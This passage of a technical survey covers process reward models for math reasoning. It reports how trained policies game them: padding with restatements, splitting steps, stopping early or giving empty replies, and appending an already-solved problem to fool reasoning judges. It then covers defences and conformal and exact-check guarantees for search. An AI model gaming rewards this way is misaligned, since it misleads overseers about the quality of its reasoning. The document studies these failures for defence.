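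Rewording the trained policy's solutions to new problems tested how much of the gain with Skywork came from style. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The remaining 57% is hardly evidence of better reasoning, given how low accuracy was.

Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The two figures come from models of different sizes, but the policy seems to have moved to a kind of text where wording affects the score far more than in ordinary solutions. A test on ordinary solutions would not have revealed this sensitivity.

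### Are these models only detecting fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are fluency detectors rather than verifiers of reasoning. This fits the smaller Skywork model fairly well but not the Qwen model, whose score dropped by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. The solution was as fluent as before, so the score must have depended on whether its content matched the question.

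The one-sentence answer is also a different kind of failure, because the sentence contains no mistake. In the notation used earlier, C(s) = 1, so even a perfect judge of step correctness would give it full marks. The reward had no term for finishing the problem. Cheng and colleagues saw policies end up giving replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or empty ones. They point out that an ordinary PRM scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

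The training test was also harsh, because AIME problems are so hard for a policy of this size that it had few correct solutions to reinforce. There was no comparison run with outcome rewards. *VeriGate*, by Agrawal and colleagues, includes that comparison on easier problems, and its results show that PRM-only training can do great damage but doesn't always. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.1% on GSM8K after training on checked answers and 31.2% after training only on the Qwen model's scores. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 92.3% and 92.0%.

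### Changes that should leave the score alone

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the form of solutions while keeping their final answers. They added steps that restate or recheck earlier work, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". Their 4,687 solutions covered 1,000 problems, and they had planted an error in about half of the solutions they generated.

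The table shows the correlation between a model's score and the correctness of the final answer, before and after the change. The last two columns give the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

| Model | Correlation before | With added steps | Reordered | Score rose: added steps | Score rose: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
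| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8% | 15.1% |

Confident wording had little effect on the correlations. A fifth model started with a correlation of only 0.10, so the correlation had little room to fall.

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, it is easy to see how padding helps. Adding m steps with average score q to k steps with average score r changes the total by

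m/(k + m) × (q − r)

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding four safe restatements that score 0.95 each to six steps that average 0.7 raises the solution's score from 0.7 to 0.8. Adding restatements can't raise the lowest step score, unless the added text changes how the model rates the steps after it.

The results for reordering are harder to interpret. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 changed solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but people had checked only the sample, so some probably remain. Those should get lower scores, which could explain some of the drops but not why so many scores rose.

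Shihab and colleagues trained no policies, so their results show weaknesses that a policy might exploit. At least one of these appears in training. *ScalePRM* reports that policies rewarded partly for their average step score wrote more and more steps as training went on.

### Too much credit for wrong steps

Process reward models can accept many wrong steps, which Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to the training labels. In the data that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a single mistake can make a long solution wrong even if most of its steps are correct. A model trained on each step separately is therefore trained mostly on correct steps and becomes biased towards labelling steps correct. On PRMBench, the Qwen model accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones.

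This bias is common but not universal. GenPRM, which writes an analysis before judging, rejected 73.9% of the wrong steps in the same comparison, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones.

The correction, PRISM, instead trains the model on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. To get more pairs without new labels, it uses a later step from the same solution as the wrong one. For example, the wrong step might be writing down the roots of a quadratic equation before simplifying it. Such a step may be true, but it comes too early, so the new score measures whether a step belongs at this point as well as whether it is correct.

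PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. It brought no clear gain on ProcessBench, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on the school problems and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting fewer wrong answers is worth rejecting more right ones, because accepting wrong answers limits the accuracy best-of-N can reach, while rejecting right ones only means drawing more samples. This holds for independent samples, but a beam search that has pruned its last feasible state can't recover by drawing more samples from the states it kept.

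A policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 42.5% on GSM8K when trained with PRISM as its only reward, up from 31.2% with the original reward model. *VeriGate* reports the same 31.2%, compared with 71.1% when the reward comes from checking answers, so PRISM's correction seems to recover a little over a quarter of the loss.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, ten steps that score 0.5 each get a higher total reward than four that score 0.9. Cheng and colleagues found that their policy learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, and to leave out the solution. They therefore gave the lowest step score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and gave later steps no credit.

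Taking the minimum postponed the failure from update 25 to about update 270. Before then, the policy did about as well as one trained on checked answers (49.3% against 48.3% on average) and needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. But these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, and finding that version requires checking answers. Every run that used only the PRM eventually failed, typically by producing the empty or irrelevant replies described above. Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but the policy can still gain reward by stopping early.

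Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score can also be exploited. In *ScalePRM*, policies trained against such models reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 updates. One exploit was to attempt the given problem and then append a different, already solved problem. A learned outcome model lasted until about update 400, then failed suddenly. Gadetsky and colleagues report that their PRM, trained without labels, led to less frequent and milder failures than one trained on human labels, but did not prevent them.

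### Anchoring the reward to checked answers

Cheng and colleagues also supplied correct answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and added a reward for matching them. Training became stable, and the average score rose to 53.3%. Almost all of the gain came from AMC23, a 40-problem test. On the other four tests, the average was 46.0% with both rewards, 45.4% with the PRM alone and 45.3% with checked answers alone. The evidence that a few checked answers prevent collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce a better policy.

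Even exact answer checks can miss bad solutions. In another run, which doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

How the two rewards are combined makes a large difference. *VeriGate* uses the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong. With this rule, the small policy scored 72.1% on GSM8K, close to the 71.1% from checked answers alone. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight brought no consistent gain. *Save the Good Prefix* also tested a fixed mixture, which did worse on average than checked answers alone with all three policies.

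A developer can also phase out the PRM during training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), agents trained to edit videos kept gathering evidence but often stopped before delivering a result. Their process reward rose while their outcome reward fell after update 30. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

### Penalising only from the first error

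*Save the Good Prefix* gives a correct answer full credit. In a wrong answer, the text before the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 gets half credit, and the rest gets none. Because this method uses the PRM's score only as a threshold, the policy gains nothing by raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.99.

Failed attempts can contain useful work. Among 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step. On eight of 30 AIME problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. It had 32 tries from each of those parts, so some of these successes may only reflect the extra attempts.

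The policy still exploited the first version by splitting its work into many small steps, so that more of the text came before the first error and earned credit. A revised version withheld credit from the last stretch of text before the error, about as long as the problem statement. With this change, three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters had average accuracy on eight tests 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with checked answers alone.

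The method still can't detect dead ends, so the dead-end move 4 + 9 = 13 in the earlier 24 game could earn half credit if the first arithmetic error came two moves later.

### What this means for oversight

Process supervision appeals to people who want to oversee AI systems because it promises to reward sound reasoning, and not just right answers reached by any route. These experiments suggest that a PRM's score becomes much weaker evidence once a policy has trained on it. *VeriGate* includes a simple check for this, which is to have a second model score the same solutions:

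| Training reward | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| PRM only when all answers are wrong | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy scores far higher than the second on the model it trained on and far lower on the other model, although both policies get almost the same share of answers right. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, and the varied results in *EST-PRM* give some reason to think this could help. But when Shihab and colleagues paired Math-Shepherd with a general language model to flag altered solutions, the pair scored only 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

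Checking final answers is the best-supported defence, but it is unavailable in the tasks where overseers would most need to rely on the reasoning, such as open-ended questions with no known answer. Tiwari and colleagues recommend stress-testing a PRM before deployment by training a policy against it. One such test may be weak evidence, though, because *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin exploiting its reward at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of samples and the learning rate.

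## What can be certified, and how learned scores are combined with exact checks

A policy can learn to get high scores from a PRM without solving the problem, whereas a sound checker rejects any false certificate the policy produces. But certificates are much easier to produce for feasible states than for dead ends.

### One solution against every alternative

A certificate of feasibility needs only one checked completion, while a certificate for a dead end has to rule out all of them.

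The satisfiability problem, SAT, shows this asymmetry clearly. It asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a formula true. Take these three clauses:

x or y; x or not-y; not-x or y

Setting both variables to true satisfies all three, which is quick to check. If the formula also contains "not-x or not-y", no assignment works, because the first two clauses force x to be true and the last two force it to be false. An argument like this is called a refutation.

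For a formula with 100 variables, a satisfying assignment is a list of 100 values, while a refutation has to exclude about 10³⁰ assignments. Some refutations are short, but others have to be long if they use only resolution, a method that combines pairs of clauses into new ones. Armin Haken proved this in 1985 with formulas that encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole. Their shortest resolution refutations grow exponentially with n. A proof by counting is short, so the length depends on which kinds of argument are allowed.

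In a search for a satisfying assignment, a state is a formula with some variables already set. A perfect dead-end detector would have to decide whether the rest of the formula is satisfiable. A neural network does either a fixed amount of work per state or an amount that grows moderately with the length of the input. Some of the limits that follow are theorems, and others rest on unproved assumptions:

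| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A model that reads at most a fixed number of symbols misjudges some longer formulas | Proved |
| A model whose work grows polynomially with the formula's length misjudges some formulas | True exactly if P ≠ NP |
| Some unsatisfiable formulas have no short refutation by resolution | Proved |
| Some have no short refutation in any proof system with quick checking | True exactly if NP ≠ coNP |

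A chain of clauses shows why the first claim holds. Suppose x₁ is true, each variable implies the next, and the last one is false. This formula is contradictory, but replacing any one link with a harmless clause makes it satisfiable. A model that does not read that link gives both versions the same verdict.

P ≠ NP means that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. NP ≠ coNP means that some yes-or-no questions always have a short proof when the answer is yes, but not always when it is no. Most researchers believe both, but nobody has proved either.

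A model can still be right about nearly every state it meets. The claims concern perfect verdicts on formulas of every length, whereas the 24 game has a finite number of states, so a program could store the verdict for each one. The claims also don't rule out safe detectors, which may answer "don't know". A language model that reasons in writing before it judges can do more work on harder states, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial limit on that work is enough for all of them.

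The asymmetry also assumes that solutions are short, which isn't always true in classical planning.

### A good record, a guarantee on average and a certificate

High accuracy on test data is weak evidence about any particular state, and it can be a poor guide to how useful a score is. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* that a model better at ranking wrong steps above right ones sometimes let a program keep less of each solution at the same level of risk.

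Their own method offers a statistical guarantee. It is conformal, which means that it uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a limited error rate on new cases from the same source. A scoring model gives every step a risk score, and the program keeps the steps before the first one whose risk exceeds the threshold. With n labelled solutions and a target error rate α, the program chooses the highest threshold for which

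(1 + number of solutions whose kept part contains an error) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For 99 solutions and a 5% target, at most four may fail, because the calculation counts the new solution as a possible fifth failure out of 100.

In one example, James has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The solution correctly calculates that he started with 90 cards and has 32 water cards left, but then gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the eight he lost. That step has a risk of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the program keeps only the first two steps. A second model continues from there and correctly answers that 33% of the cards are water cards. In tests on two collections with four repair models, kept prefixes led to more right answers than the best alternative in five of the eight combinations of collection and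 model.

The 5% is an average over all solutions, and the error rate tended to be higher for long solutions and hard problems. The guarantee also covers only labelled errors in the steps, so a kept prefix can still lead to a dead end.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee closer to value. It monitors an agent's scores and stops attempts that seem likely to fail, while limiting the share of attempts it stops among those that would have succeeded. Calibrated scores alone don't provide this limit. If every attempt at a hard task scores 0.3 and 30% of them would succeed, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but stopping every attempt below 0.4 would stop all the successful ones.

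E-valuator instead estimates how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in a failed attempt than in a successful one. It sets its threshold from the highest value this ratio reaches in each successful calibration attempt. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful attempts for calibration, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. With fewer, the program never stops an attempt. On MATH, one setting used 84% of the tokens needed to run every attempt to the end, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. A stopped attempt may still have been in a feasible state, because the method predicts only whether this solver will succeed.

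A certificate applies to one state and remains valid however the program came to examine it, even if the state had the highest score among a million candidates.

### When the search chooses its own states

A statistical guarantee does depend on how the program came to examine a state. Suppose that 5% of candidates are dead ends with scores above those of all the other candidates. A program that examines one candidate at random runs into such a dead end 5% of the time. If it takes the highest-scoring of 32 independent candidates, it picks one with probability

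1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

The guarantee for random candidates no longer applies to the ones the program uses, even though the scoring model hasn't changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains more generally that conformal guarantees are averages over all possible test cases and can fail for selected ones.

One remedy is to calibrate on cases that went through the same selection, as *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) proposes. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested this for programs that choose the best of up to 32 candidate solutions. Without it, the error rate among accepted solutions rose with the number of candidates. Calibrating this way restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates the programs accepted at most 0.5% of cases in three of the four main settings.

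Pruning creates a further problem because it changes which states come next. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets its pruning threshold by first running a search without its pruning rule. At each step, it records how far the best-scoring candidate that led to a solution fell behind the top score. It keeps the largest shortfall from each task and chooses a threshold that covers this shortfall in 95% of tasks. On new tasks, it prunes a candidate only if its score falls behind the top score by more than the threshold. Using the largest shortfall protects the whole path, so the risk doesn't multiply from step to step as it did for the learned dead-end rules.

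They illustrate this with the numbers 4, 7, 8, 8:

| First step | Numbers left | Score | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | no |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 7, 8, 2 | 80 | no |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 76 | yes: (7 − 1) × 4 |

Keeping only the top two states discards the only feasible one. The new rule keeps it if the threshold is at least 6. Scoring each candidate more times wouldn't necessarily help. In a separate test, a language model scored possible next cities on a 50-city tour. When the best choice wasn't the nearest city, the model ranked it 5.11 on average, with either one or 16 scores per candidate.

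The 95% guarantee covers only the path the original search would have taken, and only in tasks where that search meets a candidate that leads to a solution. Once the program prunes, it uses the saved effort elsewhere and can reach states the original search would have missed. Qian and colleagues measured this altered search but give no guarantee for it. With 100 requests per task, a valid path survived in 97.5% of the 24-game tests and 99.8% of the block-stacking tests. Averaged over all tasks and search methods, pruning saved 6–9% of model requests, depending on the budget. Success fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the 24 game and rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points in block-stacking.

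*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) restores a guarantee in a related setting, where a model's predictions influence which cases it is applied to next. The method reweights the calibration cases by how much more or less likely they are under the new distribution. Using it in a search program would require knowing these relative likelihoods, and reweighting cannot help with states that could never occur during calibration.

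### The methods compared on two states

The last two columns give the ideal verdict on two states from the first worked example, of which only 4, 4, 10 is feasible.

| Method | Question answered | Source of labels | Typical error | What it certifies | 4, 4, 10 | 10, 13, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer check | Is the finished answer right? | Known answers, tests or formal rules | Accepts a right answer with wrong reasoning | The property it checks | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |
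| Learned outcome model | Does the finished answer look right? | Finished attempts marked right or wrong | Accepts convincing wrong answers | Nothing | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |
| Process reward model | Are the steps so far correct? | People, judging models or proof tools | Accepts wrong steps | Nothing | correct | correct |
| Value model | How likely is this policy to succeed? | Sampled completions | Scores too high for weak policies | Nothing | the policy's success rate | 0 |
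| Learned dead-end detector | Is this a dead end? | Small tasks, searched completely | Rejects unfamiliar feasible states | Nothing, unless someone proves the rule | don't know | dead end |
| Conformal pruning threshold | Is the score too far behind to keep? | Finished searches | Loses its guarantee when the search changes | An average survival rate | keep | prune |
| Safe detector from planning | Is this a dead end? | None; it uses the task's rules | Misses dead ends | Every dead end it reports | don't know | dead end |
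| Exhaustive search | Does any correct completion exist? | None; it uses the task's rules | Runs out of time | Feasibility or a dead end | feasible | dead end |

### Learned scores for ordering, safe detectors for pruning

A program can use a learned score to decide which state to extend next, and discard a state only when a safe detector reports a dead end. A bad score then wastes time but can't remove a solution.

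In *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Musayev uses a learned dead-end label only to order the search. The planner puts states with the label behind all the others and sorts each group by estimated distance to the goal. In one example, the state with the shortest estimated distance, 7, has the label, so the planner first extends states with estimates of 8 and 10.

Best-first search finds a solution eventually, however bad its score, if a solution exists and these conditions hold:

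- The program discards only proven dead ends and repeated states.
- The policy eventually proposes every possible next step.
- An exact check recognises a correct answer.
- The number of states is finite.
- The program doesn't run out of time or memory.

Each extension removes one state from a finite list, so the program eventually reaches every remaining state. For an average 24-game puzzle, no ordering requires more than 3,698 extensions.

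With infinitely many states, a bad score can lead the program down an endless branch. The program can avoid getting stuck there by extending the oldest waiting state every tenth turn. A state behind m older ones then waits at most 10(m + 1) turns. If each state has finitely many next steps, the program eventually reaches every solution.

Language models often break the second condition. Suppose a program samples eight next steps from a state and never returns for more. If each sample has a 1% chance of producing a necessary step, the program misses that step about 92% of the time. This has the same effect as pruning, even though no detector has rejected anything.

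### A learned guess followed by an exact check

If a safe detector's exact check is slow, a learned model can select which states to run it on. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 states are dead ends, and a learned detector flags 290 of them along with 20 feasible states. The program then runs the exact check on 310 states instead of 1,000. The check clears the 20 false alarms, and the ten missed dead ends only add search time. If a check doesn't finish, the program moves the state to the back of the queue. A model can also propose the certificate, since a wrong proposal fails the check.

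*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proven conflicts from suspected ones during search. Its checker can pass a step, return "unknown", or reject the step and identify a conflict, which is a set of earlier decisions that cannot all appear in a correct solution. After a rejection, the program backtracks to the conflict and avoids that combination from then on, as the prover hopCoP does. It stores only certified conflicts as permanent rules.

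In one 24-game example, a solver given 1, 3, 4 and 6 computes 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 10 = 14. Trying every continuation shows that the numbers left after the first step, 4, 4 and 6, cannot make 24, so the first step alone is the conflict. The solver therefore backtracks past the second step to the start, from which it can find 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24.

This depth-first search provably finds a solution whenever one exists, under conditions much like those for best-first search. On graph-colouring problems with 30 variables, it reduced the median number of checks from 223.5 to 134.5. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, it solved an average of 75.9% of problems across five collections, compared with 72.5% for Tree of Thoughts. A version that used uncertified conflicts as soft guidance solved 74.9% and needed 14.3 checks per problem instead of 10.9.

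### Exact checks before the learned ranking

Fast exact checks can also remove invalid steps before a learned model ranks the rest. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) points out that if a share ρ of k candidate steps fails the exact check, the model scores only (1 − ρ)k of them. With 64 candidates and a 30% failure rate, the model scores about 45.

Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, calls such checks feasibility gates. One gate rejects steps that the program can't parse, that use undefined symbols or that apply an operation to the wrong kind of expression. The other rejects steps that contradict known constraints. A learned ranking then decides which of the remaining steps go to a more expensive verifier, and the program checks more of them when the ranking scores are widely spread. These are the results on 500 MATH problems with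 a 1-billion-parameter solver:

| Version | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Gates only | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Gates and a distance score | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The full method uses 30% fewer calls than the version without gates, although the abstract gives a saving of 44%. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from ranking and from deciding how many steps to check, both of which happen after the gates.

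Here "feasibility" means only that a step is allowed, which is a narrower sense than elsewhere. The gates test for this, so 4 + 9 = 13 would pass. The compute-heavy verifier is a value model, so it can reject a step that leads to a solution.

An exact check can still give bad results if it enforces a bad constraint. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), a language model turns a player's intentions in the board game Risk into constraints, and a program applies them during the search. Some of these constraints were too strict and eliminated good moves.

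### Checking stated properties while a model reasons

Reasoning models often write long texts without clear steps that can be checked. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this problem called LLM-Process-Modulo. At regular intervals, a program copies the unfinished text and asks the model to state its current position in a fixed format. A checker tests this statement while the model continues the original text. If the checker finds an error, the program returns to the point where it made the copy, adds a description of the error and lets the model continue from there.

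The next table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model. "Best of four" counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right, and uses about four times as many tokens as a single attempt.

| Task | What the checker tests | One attempt | Best of four | With checks | Tokens with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Each move is possible and the turns are correct | 88.5% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 133% |
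| Maps | Each claim is consistent with the description | 74.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 153% |
| 24 game | The expression uses each number once and equals 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 62% |
| Hardest logic puzzles | The assignments are consistent with the clues | 79.2% | 97.4% | 89.6% | 103% |
| Writing code | The code compiles | 56.1% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 134% |

The checks beat best-of-four only on mazes and maps, where they test something other than the final answer. Tree of Thoughts, which relied on the language model's own judgment of unfinished solutions, solved only 1.2% of the logic puzzles and used almost nine times as many tokens on them as a single attempt.

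These checkers test different things. The maze checker tests whether a step is correct. The 24-game checker tests a proposed answer early, which saves tokens when the answer is right, but it can't show that 10, 13, 13 is a dead end. If the puzzle checker considers all the clues together, it tests feasibility exactly, because any assignment it finds consistent can be extended to a full solution. But a solver that can do this for every state can also solve the puzzle without the language model.

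The guarantee covers only the properties the checker tests. The program outputs "No solution" after too many failed corrections, so the problem may still have a solution.
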